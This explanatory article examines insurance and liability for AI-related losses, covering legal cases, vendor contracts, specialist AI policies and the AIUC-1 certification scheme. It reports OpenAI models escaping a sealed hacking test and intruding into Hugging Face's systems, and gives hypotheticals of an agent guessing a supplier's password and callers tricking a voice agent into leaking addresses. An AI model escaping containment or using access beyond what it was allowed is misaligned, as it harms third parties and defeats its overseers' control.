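Losses linked to AI have varied enormously in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information. In a Hong Kong fraud described by S&P Global, an employee transferred about $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. CSIS identifies the firm as Arup, an engineering company. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim, which is not yet a loss, over the AI summaries in its search results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action brought by authors, as Dey (2025) reported for Reuters.

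An average across this range is almost useless for setting a price. If 999 customers lost $600 each and one lost $1.5 billion, the average loss would be about $1.5 million, far from what any customer lost.

CSIS traces all four cases to the same failure, an AI system that confidently generates false content. That fits Air Canada and the claim against Google, but Arup lost money to criminals who used AI as a tool, and Anthropic's settlement was about copying books. An insurer could price chatbot errors, fraud and copyright separately, and the range of losses within each would be narrower. Abraham and Sharkey want courts to separate kinds of AI liability for a similar reason. A deployer that needs cover for wrong answers about allergies shouldn't pay a premium based on copyright settlements.

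### OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's settlement

Model developers face the largest claims. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's summary of the story, another source put the figure significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. Kalinich, whose firm worked with OpenAI on its insurance, said the industry didn't have enough capacity for model providers, meaning that insurers and reinsurers weren't willing to put enough money behind the risk.

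Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) lists some of the lawsuits OpenAI faced at the time. The New York Times and a group of authors were suing over copyright, with possible damages in the billions, and a family was suing over the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. If OpenAI settled its copyright cases for the same amount as Anthropic, $300 million of insurance would cover a fifth of the settlement.

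The policy may not apply to OpenAI's current lawsuits. Insurers don't normally sell cover for a lawsuit a customer already faces, and they often refuse to pay for deliberate acts, which could include copying books. The $300 million is therefore a better guide to how much risk insurers will accept from OpenAI than to how much they will pay towards its current lawsuits.

The developers can afford settlements of this size without insurance. According to Semafor, OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 40 times Anthropic's settlement. Dey reports that both companies were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, and that Anthropic was already using some of its own funds.

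Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing a year later gave more detail. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement. The filing warns of catastrophic incidents with losses beyond insurers' "capacity or expertise", in the words of EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warnings show that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to pay for a catastrophe, but not how likely one is, since companies list remote dangers in these filings partly because investors can sue over risks that were left out.

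Both companies have reportedly looked at captives, which are subsidiaries licensed to insure their parent company. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and pays it a yearly premium. If the developer loses a $200 million lawsuit, the captive pays. This sets money aside in advance and gives the developer direct access to reinsurers, which can cover part of a very large loss. But unless reinsurers take a share, the group as a whole still bears the $200 million. A captive may therefore give a developer more reason to be careful than an ordinary policy would, although it also removes the outside underwriter who might have insisted on precautions.

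Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS. OpenAI may be further behind. An undated OpenAI job advertisement for a Head of Insurance and Risk Management says the person hired will lead the evaluation of captives, including whether one is feasible.

### What vendor contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts usually prevent a deployer from recovering most of its losses from the company that built the model. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. CSIS says Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, and cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which says these contracts typically include no promise about how well the model will perform.

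Suppose the restaurant pays $200 a month for its chatbot and the diner with the nut allergy wins $90,000. The restaurant can recover at most $2,400 from the vendor, and without a performance promise it may recover nothing. If the restaurant's general liability policy excludes generative AI, it has to pay at least $87,600 itself.

The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify business customers, or pay claims on their behalf, if someone sues over copyright or similar rights. These promises don't extend to bodily injury, defamation, discrimination, fraud or regulators' fines. A restaurant would therefore have to pay the claim itself if its chatbot made a diner ill, although the vendor might pay if the chatbot copied a rival's menu.

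CSIS argues that such contracts push AI risk down to the smaller companies and consumers least able to bear it. That is right for injuries and bad advice, but Anthropic bore the $1.5 billion settlement itself. Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing, so it has accepted some open-ended risk from customers. The cap also binds only the parties to the contract, so the diner, who never signed it, could still try to sue the developer directly. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care.

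Large deployers don't necessarily get much better terms. There are few leading model developers, and CSIS says big companies routinely accept terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers.

### The law that makes deployers liable

Most claims against deployers rest on general law that is older than AI. In the United States, the allergic diner would probably sue for negligence, arguing that a careful restaurant would have tested its chatbot on allergy questions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled that Air Canada had been negligent in letting its chatbot mislead a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

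British law is similar. According to CSIS, a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 mostly doesn't treat AI systems as products. An injured person therefore usually has to prove negligence. Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care with AI involves, so insurers can't easily predict how often their customers will lose such cases.

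In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Jia and colleagues cite research by Li and Faure, who argue that clear definitions and presumptions of this kind would make AI risks more insurable. The presumptions would also have helped more claimants win, so claims would have been more predictable for insurers but probably more numerous.

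In 2024, the EU revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. The new version counts software, including AI systems, as a product. As adopted, it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so it has not yet affected claims. It is aimed mainly at developers and sellers. A company that only uses an AI tool is not its manufacturer, but one that substantially modifies the tool may count as one.

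Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law quoted by CSIS, thinks the revision leaves in place the limits that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. That version produced few successful claims, and most victims relied on national law instead. A European deployer's liability will therefore still depend mainly on the country where the harm occurs. The EU's AI Act adds duties and fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but no system for compensating victims.

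### Hugging Face and a break-in without an employee

These rules all assume that someone at the company did something, even if that was only failing to check a chatbot. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its internal systems for about four days. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its AI. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off, when the models found a previously unknown flaw and got out onto the internet.

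Hugging Face's own losses are easier to cover, because cyber insurance normally pays to investigate a break-in and restore systems, whoever is responsible. An insurer that paid could then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

It is much less clear which policy would protect OpenAI. General liability insurers usually don't count data as physical property, and a professional liability insurer could object that Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, was not a client. Cyber cover is mainly for attacks on the policyholder's own systems. Any insurer could also argue that OpenAI expected harm when it switched off the guardrails. OpenAI could reply that it sealed the environment to prevent this. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A ruling that it was foreseeable would help the insurers'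 argument, but foreseeable harm and expected harm are different legal tests.

How a policy defines "user" may decide whether it pays. CSIS cites a review of the incident, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, which advised companies to check that definition in their cyber and technology policies. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own. The Lloyd's Market Association's model cyber clauses treat AI as software, which falls within their definition of a computer system. An agent's malfunction could therefore be covered by a cyber policy, but it could also fall under a cyber exclusion in a property or liability policy.

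The Hugging Face incident may also be more than one loss. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity linked to its models. If 100 of them each claimed $3 million, they would use up the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had. OpenAI and its insurers would then have to decide whether the claims came from one event or 100 separate ones.

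CSIS notes that none of the summer's incidents caused substantial harm. But ordinary businesses now use agents too. Suppose an accountancy firm tells an agent to collect a missing invoice, and the agent guesses a supplier's password and locks the supplier out of its accounts for two days. The supplier loses $80,000 and sues the firm. Because the supplier isn't a client, the firm's professional liability insurer may refuse to pay. The cyber insurer may argue that the agent doesn't meet the policy's definition of a user. The model's developer owes the firm at most a year of fees. The firm could avoid much of this dispute by asking its cyber insurer, before renewal, to add software agents to that definition.

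## Policies that pay when an AI system fails: Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo

Policies with affirmative AI cover differ mainly in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays. The reinsurer Munich Re pays when an AI system makes more mistakes than the contract allows. Testudo, the start-up backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, pays when someone brings a claim over a company's use of generative AI. Armilla, a Canadian agency that also sells on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, combines the two.

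### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re insured its first AI system, a fraud detector, in 2018, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The product, aiSure, found few takers at first, as Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports. Business later picked up, and in 2021 the company formed a dedicated AI team. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper, describes three versions:

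- An AI vendor guarantees its product's performance to customers, for example that a fraud detector will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Munich Re pays the losses if it doesn't.
- A business insures AI that it runs itself, such as a carmaker's final quality check.
- An organisation insures against lawsuits alleging that its AI discriminates, such as a university that uses AI to screen applicants.

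One vendor with such a guarantee is TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries. Carmakers want the estimates because they would otherwise have to take the battery out and test it, as Carrier Management explained in 2022.

Michael Berger, who leads Munich Re's AI insurance research, said that the policy can pay from the first error or only once the error rate crosses a threshold, whatever the cause (Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*). It can pay without anyone having to sue. Munich Re's *aiSelf* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI. Munich Re pays for overvaluations that a human valuer would not have made, so somebody has to establish how a human would have valued the same property.

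### An invoice policy with a 5% error rate

Suppose a software vendor uses AI to read 100,000 invoices a year for a wholesaler. It guarantees an error rate of no more than 5%, promises to pay $50 for every error above that, and insures the promise. The system gets 8% of the invoices wrong. That is 8,000 errors, or 3,000 more than the guarantee allows, so the vendor owes $150,000 and the insurer pays it.

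The 8% error rate is hard to establish. A wholesaler that checked every invoice by hand wouldn't need the AI, so in practice someone checks a sample. If a random sample of 400 invoices contains 32 errors, the best estimate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 5.3% and 10.7%. The correct payment would then be between about $17,000 and $283,000. Checking 10,000 invoices narrows that range to between $123,000 and $177,000, but costs more.

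Small samples also cost the insurer money when the AI system performs as promised. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, a sample of 400 will show more than 5% in nearly half of all years, and an insurer that paid on the sample result would lose about $22,000 a year on average. To reduce this loss, it can insist on a larger sample or set the threshold above the error rate it expects. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation".

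The parties also have to agree on what counts as an error. If the AI reads the amount correctly but drops the last line of the address, the vendor will want to count the invoice as correct, while the wholesaler will want to collect the $50. If 1% of the invoices are debatable like this, $50,000 depends on the definition. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that under its aiSure policy, the AI provider and its customer agree the performance guarantee between them. For generative AI, Munich Re develops the tests together with the provider. The provider therefore has a large part in designing the measurement, even though it would rather not admit to a shortfall. The insurer has the same interest once the policy is in force, so the wholesaler should want the right to check its own sample of invoices.

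A flat $50 will also rarely match the real loss. One misread invoice could cost the wholesaler $200,000, but the policy would pay nothing if the year's error rate was 4%. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. It is worst for discrimination cover, where a company can lose a lawsuit even if the model it uses does well on the agreed fairness measure, as Munich Re acknowledges in its white paper.

### When the data or the model changes

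The AI's error rate depends on the documents as well as the software. Suppose the AI misreads 4% of typed invoices and 14% of handwritten ones. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, the overall rate is 5%. If the wholesaler takes on many small suppliers and the handwritten share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 8% and the insurer owes $150,000, even though the AI reads each kind as accurately as before.

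Prosiegel calls this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ from those in training. In concept drift, by contrast, the right answer to the same input changes. A new tax rule might move delivery charges into another category, so that the AI files them wrongly although the invoices look the same. Berger's description suggests that the insurer would pay in both cases. But an insurer that promised this without limits would be insuring the wholesaler's choice of suppliers, so the contract needs to define which documents it covers.

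Generative AI adds a problem because vendors often build on a foundation model, a general model from a company such as OpenAI, which can change it at any time. For these products, Munich Re wants a test tied to one task, clear limits on what users can ask, and an agreed definition of a false answer. If the foundation model gets worse, the insurer can pause the cover, move the threshold, or change the fee, according to the white paper.

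These options protect the insurer from the shared faults that make AI hard to insure, but they can remove cover just when the customer needs it. If the insurer raises the threshold from 5% to 8% after a bad update, the wholesaler receives nothing for the same 8,000 errors. The notice terms are therefore important, because 60 days' warning would give the wholesaler time to go back to checking invoices by hand.

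### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer. The policy covered legal costs and liabilities when an AI system underperformed, according to Armilla (2025). One mistake would not be enough to trigger a payout, according to a Financial Times article from the following month, *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*. The insurer could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

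A threshold like this protects a business better against many small errors than against a single serious one, such as the restaurant's chatbot telling a customer with a nut allergy that the pesto was safe. If that chatbot answers 20,000 questions a year and the policy expects 95% accuracy, it can give 1,000 wrong answers, including the one about the pesto, without triggering the cover.

In January 2026 Armilla raised the policy's limit to $25 million per organisation and described the scope as "all risks", adding cover for regulatory violations, data leaks and failures by AI agents (Armilla (2026)). The regulatory cover pays defence costs and any fines that the law allows insurers to pay. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives a limit of $5 million per model, so a company with one chatbot can't insure it for $25 million.

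The same page gives three example claims. In one, a procurement firm's AI agent falls below an agreed order-accuracy score and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. In another, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, and customers bring a class action. Armilla mentions an agreed score only in the procurement case, which suggests that some claims no longer depend on one.

Testudo started underwriting in January 2026. Its policy does not use an accuracy score. According to Big “I”, the policy covers financial loss from AI errors, intellectual property infringement and defamation, bodily injury, property damage, and unintended disclosure of data. The allergic diner's $90,000 claim would count as bodily injury. The policy is claims-made, so the restaurant would still need to hold it when she claims, perhaps a year after the meal. The limit is now $9.25 million per customer,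 after the insurers Atrium and QBE joined Apollo in backing the product.

| | aiSure, Munich Re | Armilla | Testudo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | The AI misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | A claim by a third party or an investigation, in some cases only if the AI underperforms | A claim over AI-generated output |
| Published limit | €15 million in the version sold by Mosaic | $25 million per organisation, $5 million per model | $9.25 million |
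| Typical buyer | AI vendors, and firms running their own AI | AI vendors and firms using AI, built or bought | Firms using a vendor's AI |
| Review before sale | Development process and past performance data | Technical review of each system | Model provider, application and type of business |

### AI wording in ordinary policies

A business may find it simpler to add AI cover to a policy it already holds. CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced in June that it would add explicit AI wording to seven policies. Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio* lists them as technology errors and omissions, professional liability, eHealth, intellectual property, management liability, media and cyber. The new wording names hallucinations (false content that an AI presents as fact), AI-generated content and model drift. According to CFC, the media version took effect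 on July 30. McGee's (2026) *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* reported that the intellectual property version followed in September.

CFC has not launched a separate AI policy because it regards AI as something that speeds up existing risks. This avoids some disputes between insurers over which policy should pay. Armilla and Chaucer addressed the same problem in February 2026 by selling their policies together, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss (Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*). None of CFC's seven policies is general liability, though, which is where American insurers can now attach the standard exclusions, so CFC's policies would not restore the restaurant's cover for the allergic diner's injury.

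The cyber insurer Coalition introduced a narrower endorsement in December 2025 that pays for responding to a deepfake. Leung and colleagues point out that reimbursement for money a deceived employee sends still depends on crime cover. In a fraud like the $25 million one at Arup, the transferred money is nearly the whole loss.

In October 2024, AXA XL added an endorsement for generative AI to its cyber policy. It covers data poisoning (corruption of the data that trains a model), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm whose staff only use ChatGPT is not covered. CSIS argues that insurers find it easier to cover a customer who controls the model, because they can check its training data and testing.

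Mosaic's aiSure policy is only for developers and vendors, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Testudo said before its launch that it would not insure developers or vendors, including those that customise a foundation model to build a product. A company that only uses someone else's model can go to Testudo or Armilla, though CSIS says Testudo aims at middle-sized and large companies, and Armilla sells through brokers in the United States and Canada. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small firms in March 2026. Shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the company's approval, may be most of the AI in use in a small business, but Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers it.

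The Geneva Association reports that AI extensions usually come with conditions or a sublimit, which is a lower cap on one kind of loss. Preet Gill of the broker Lockton gave the Financial Times the example of a $5 million policy with a $25,000 sublimit for AI. Under that policy, the restaurant owner would pay at least $65,000 of the diner's $90,000. Lockton sells Armilla's policies, so Gill had a reason to choose an unflattering example.

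### What underwriters check, and whether it lowers the price

Of the published review processes, Munich Re's is the most thorough. Its underwriters first examine how the customer built the model, whether the training data is representative, and how the customer monitors and updates the system. They then use past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Berger told Computer Weekly that the process requires the customer's cooperation and that the premium depends on the model's robustness.

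In the invoice example, the insurer's expected payment depends on how much the error rate varies as well as on its average. If the yearly error rate averages 4% and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it would pass 5% in about one year in six, and the insurer would expect to pay about $4,200 a year. With the same average but a standard deviation of two points, the expected payment is about $19,800. If the vendor instead cut the average to 3% and kept the deviation at one point, the expected payment would be about $400. A vendor that improves its product should therefore get a much lower quote, and the insurer can verify the improvement.

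Armilla also prices from a technical review. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters that test data from hundreds of AI systems lets the company estimate failures and losses without years of claims data (Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025)). Tests can show how often a chatbot is wrong, but a liability premium also depends on how often wrong answers lead to lawsuits and what those lawsuits cost, which tests predict less well.

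Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, an article published by Armilla, say that evidence of good governance also affects Armilla's terms and prices. Such evidence includes alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They give no example of a discount.

Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, now requires customers to answer structured questions about AI governance before it will offer cover, according to CSIS, which gives no figure for how much good answers affect the premium. These answers are less direct evidence of likely losses than an error rate. A restaurant owner can truthfully report having an AI policy and a person responsible for it without ever having asked the chatbot about pesto. Practice also varies between insurers. The IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that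 insurers look at a company's AI practices, but people in the industry expect standard approaches to take time. Fenwick notes that some insurers respond to AI with closer scrutiny or higher premiums. With those insurers, good answers might only spare a customer an increase.

Testudo asks for much less. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's model provider, application and business. The company promised not to carry out time-consuming audits. Two restaurants could give the same three answers and get the same quote even if only one had tested its chatbot. Testudo monitors American lawsuits to see where liability is arising and helps customers reduce their risk, but it is not known whether that advice affects the premium.

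Insurance may also replace some of the buyer's own checks. Munich Re tells AI vendors that a guarantee can shorten sales by removing the need for long trials, and asks why a buyer would run them "when the outcome is insured". The buyer loses nothing by skipping the trial if Munich Re's review is better, but a trial uses the buyer's own documents, so it might have revealed the handwritten invoices.

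Harbor is a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026. Hinton reports that it plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring could solve the problem that insurers can't see how customers use AI. If the restaurant's agent tried to order cashews instead of pine nuts, Harbor could stop the order and would have a record of it.

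Harbor has a reason to block too much, because it would pay for a harmful action it let through, while the customer would bear the loss from a harmless one it blocked. However, customers can leave if it constantly interrupts their agents. Harbor has published no prices, so it is unknown whether a company whose agents need less blocking would pay less. Its $10 million also has to pay for staff and software, so it would need a bigger insurer or reinsurer to back large coverage limits.

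### Premiums, policies sold and claims paid

Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo do not give premiums, numbers of policies sold or claims paid in their product documents, and CFC's announcements and Harbor's launch also omitted these figures. Without them, it is impossible to say whether any of these policies is good value or how often the insurers dispute claims. Armilla says more than 500 AI evaluations inform its work, but that figure does not show how many policies it has sold.

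The public evidence mostly concerns what insurers offer. Leung and colleagues compared 26 products, endorsements and exclusions, of which 14 advertise AI cover. Of the insurers' public positions that were clear enough to classify, 53% were affirmative. Leung and colleagues treat the 53% figure as an upper bound because they accepted marketing descriptions without seeing the contracts. The figure also counts all products equally, regardless of how many customers each one has.

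Besides TWAICE, the few publicly known customers include MKIII, which used Armilla's cover to guarantee the accuracy of its loan model to lenders, and Private AI, whose chief executive says Armilla's warranty helps in sales to large companies. Neither MKIII nor Private AI has described making a claim.

Deloitte estimates that the AI insurance market could reach $5 billion before 2032, according to Reuters. Without a published figure for today's premiums, nobody can check whether the market is on course to do so.

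Ramakrishnan told The Logic that demand will "take off" if even a few of the lawsuits over AI lead to big payouts. The Logic suggested that AI insurance could in theory have covered Air Canada's costs when its chatbot misled a passenger. But most business policies have a deductible larger than the C$812 award, so the airline would probably have paid the award itself.

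## Cover that depends on a safety certificate: AIUC-1 and ElevenLabs

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes safety rules for AI agents and arranges insurance for products that meet them. This comes closer than any other AI policy on the market to making the insurer a safety regulator. Munich Re and Armilla also review an AI system before they insure it, but they use each review for only one sale. AIUC's rules form a standard called AIUC-1, and a company that meets it gets a certificate to show its customers.

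AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, is a former product lead at Anthropic. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, has been an insurance partner at McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates AI models. Traditional insurers back the policies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), so they presumably pay most of any claim.

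### From audit to cover

AIUC-1 had 51 requirements as of March 2026, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026). They fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the number changes.

A vendor of AI agents goes through four steps:

1. An outside auditor checks its policies and working practices. The audit firm Schellman was the first that AIUC accredited, and the British standards body BSI now does this work too, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.
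2. Testers attack the product, for example with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message or document to hijack the agent.
3. If the vendor passes, it gets a certificate for a year, and testing continues every quarter.
4. Insurers use the results to decide whether to offer cover.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, describes the quarterly tests as third-party, meaning that the vendor doesn't test itself. But AIUC, which issues the certificates, also runs the tests, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

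Requirement D001 prescribes safeguards against hallucinations, such as "groundedness filters and user-facing citations", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report whose lead author works for AIUC. A groundedness filter compares the agent's answer with the documents it was given and blocks claims that they don't support. The citations let the user check the source. To earn a certificate, the agent must also reach a set score in outside tests. Other requirements cover "unauthorized AI agent actions", such as issuing a refund without permission. Software can produce the evidence for some of the 51 requirements, while people have to write the rest.

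Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other standards for AI:

| Standard | Published by | Revised | Minimum test score | What it requires on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Every few years | No | Nothing specific; the company defines and documents its own checks |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Every few years | No | Nothing; it recommends safeguards |
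| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | No | A general check for invalid outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Named safeguards and a passed test |

The comparison favours AIUC's product, and the report discloses the conflict of interest. Its other authors checked the comparison for fairness but took no position on which standard is better. The report also says that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and that vendors have to keep up with its changes. The minimum score is still a real difference, because a restaurant could meet a documentation standard by keeping good records on a chatbot that gets allergy questions wrong.

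### What ElevenLabs tested and what the policy covers

ElevenLabs sells AI voices and voice agents, which companies use to answer customer calls, make sales and schedule appointments. On February 11, 2026, it announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs (2026) reported over three million voice agents on its platform.

AIUC's policy is the first only among policies of its kind. TBPN Digest called it the world's first for an AI agent, but Armilla had announced cover for failures by AI agents in January.

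ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reported that the testers modelled their scenarios on documented AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. If they divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents had passed every test in a category, their true failure rate there could be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, a restaurant's voice agent that answers 1,000 allergy questions a year would get seven wrong. The real rate may be lower, because the testers were trying to make the agents fail and most callers are not.

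The tests also can't have covered three million set-ups. Suppose the restaurant gives its voice agent last year's allergen list, which leaves out the cashews in the pesto. When a customer asks about nuts, the agent reads the list correctly and says there are none. A groundedness filter would let the answer through because the document supports it. The certificate is good evidence about the product ElevenLabs sells, but much weaker evidence about how a particular deployer uses it.

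The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent telling a customer something untrue. These descriptions don't make clear whether the policy would pay if a diner went to hospital, or who could claim on it. Coverager describes the policy as insuring the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Either those customers hold the cover, or ElevenLabs does and can claim when a customer blames it. In the second case, the restaurant would have to pay the diner first and then try to recover the money from ElevenLabs under their contract.

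Another dispute could arise over whether the underlying model caused a loss. AIUC-1 has no requirements for the company that supplies the model an agent runs on. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by faults in that model, including its hallucinations, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. It is unclear whether the ElevenLabs policy has this exclusion. If it does, the insurer would have to find out what caused a false answer. An adjuster might ask the model the same question on its own, look at the documents the agent retrieved, and check whether the vendor's instructions led it to a wrong answer. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify that work.

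Standalone AI policies now have limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who cite the websites of AIUC and Munich Re and a news article about Armilla. They think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. The $50 million limit is probably AIUC's, since Armilla's published limit is $25 million. The terms and price of ElevenLabs' policy don't appear to be public.

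### After a failed test

An agent that passes in January can fail in June because its vendor has changed it or attackers have found a new trick. For AI standards in general, Trout and colleagues propose that an auditor check the vendor in two rounds, with time in between to fix any problems found in the first. The insurer would help with the fixes. A vendor that made them would keep its certificate and insurance terms, while one that didn't would face a higher premium or lose its policy at renewal. It is unclear whether AIUC follows a procedure like this after a failed quarterly test.

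Whether cover continues after a failed test matters to anyone the agent harms. Suppose a voice agent fails its June test because callers can trick it into reading out other people's addresses. In July, before the vendor has fixed it, someone steals 5,000 addresses this way. If the cover continues until renewal, the insurer pays for a weakness it already knew about. If the policy depends on a valid certificate, the insurer can refuse to pay. Trout and colleagues see this as a strength of certificates, and note that a lapsed security certificate can already lead to disputes over cyber claims.

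Refusing to pay gives the vendor the strongest reason to fix the agent quickly, but it may leave the 5,000 people with nothing if the vendor is too small to pay them itself. A reasonable compromise would be for the insurer to keep paying for 30 days after a failed test, and to end cover for that weakness only if the vendor hasn't fixed it by then. Because the agent could keep giving out addresses during those 30 days, the insurer might also require the vendor to switch off that function in the meantime.

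### The argument that this works as regulation

The case for AIUC's model starts with insurers' financial incentives. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers profit by pricing risk accurately and preventing losses, so they have good reason to write standards, fund research and audit customers. If a test is too easy, bad products get through and the insurer pays the claims, whereas an ordinary auditor gets its fee either way. The paper adds that the UK has more than 500 firms offering checks on AI, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body.

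In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect business customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Trout, Dattani and Kvist also conclude that vendors soon have to make such promises to compete. Smaller vendors can't make them credibly on their own, so they buy insurance, and to get it they have to adopt the safeguards insurers require. A large bank could therefore make a start-up improve its product by asking for the certificate.

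Kvist compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, an audit report on data security that many business customers expect from software suppliers. He told Fortune that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. He also predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents, a hundred times Deloitte's estimate for AI insurance.

The copyright example supports only part of this argument. It shows that a promise can spread quickly once customers expect it, but Microsoft could afford its promise without an outside insurer, and no auditor had to approve the product first. Trout, Dattani and Kvist name no small vendor that made its AI safer to get insured. ElevenLabs is a better example because it had to pass the tests, but its figures give the number of tests and not what it changed to pass them, which would matter most.

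Insurers also have an incentive to prevent harm only when they might have to pay a claim for it. Trout and colleagues write that diffuse harms to society don't interest insurers, because nobody can sue over them. AIUC-1 nevertheless has a society domain. An insurer loses money if an agent leaks a customer's records, but probably not if a million agents make scam calls slightly more convincing. The society requirements therefore depend more on AIUC's good intentions than the data requirements do.

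### Who loses money if the test is weak

*What to Make of AIUC-1* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the cover. The vendor chooses its own auditor. A company in AIUC's position earns more when more vendors pass, but it also earns more over time if its certificate has a good reputation. Which incentive is stronger depends largely on how much of the cost of claims the company bears.

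Suppose a vendor pays a $500,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $100,000 as commission, and the insurers behind the policy pay all the claims. (These figures are invented because AIUC's terms with its insurers don't appear to be public.) If AIUC makes its test easier and a riskier vendor passes, adding $300,000 to the expected claims, AIUC still earns its $100,000. Even if it had to pay a tenth of all claims, the easier test would cost it only $30,000 on that vendor, and the insurers would pay the rest. The main threat to AIUC is that the insurers notice and stop backing its policies, but they may notice late because claims over a wrong answer or a data leak can take years to settle.

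TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's credit ratings. That should worry a buyer, because before 2008 rating agencies gave top marks to mortgage securities that later failed. The sellers of the securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies did not have to cover investors' losses. AIUC's model improves on this only if the companies that pay the claims also examine the tests closely. Reinsurers, which are one step further from the tests, have the same problem. Trout and colleagues fault them for allowing lax underwriting by the insurers they back.

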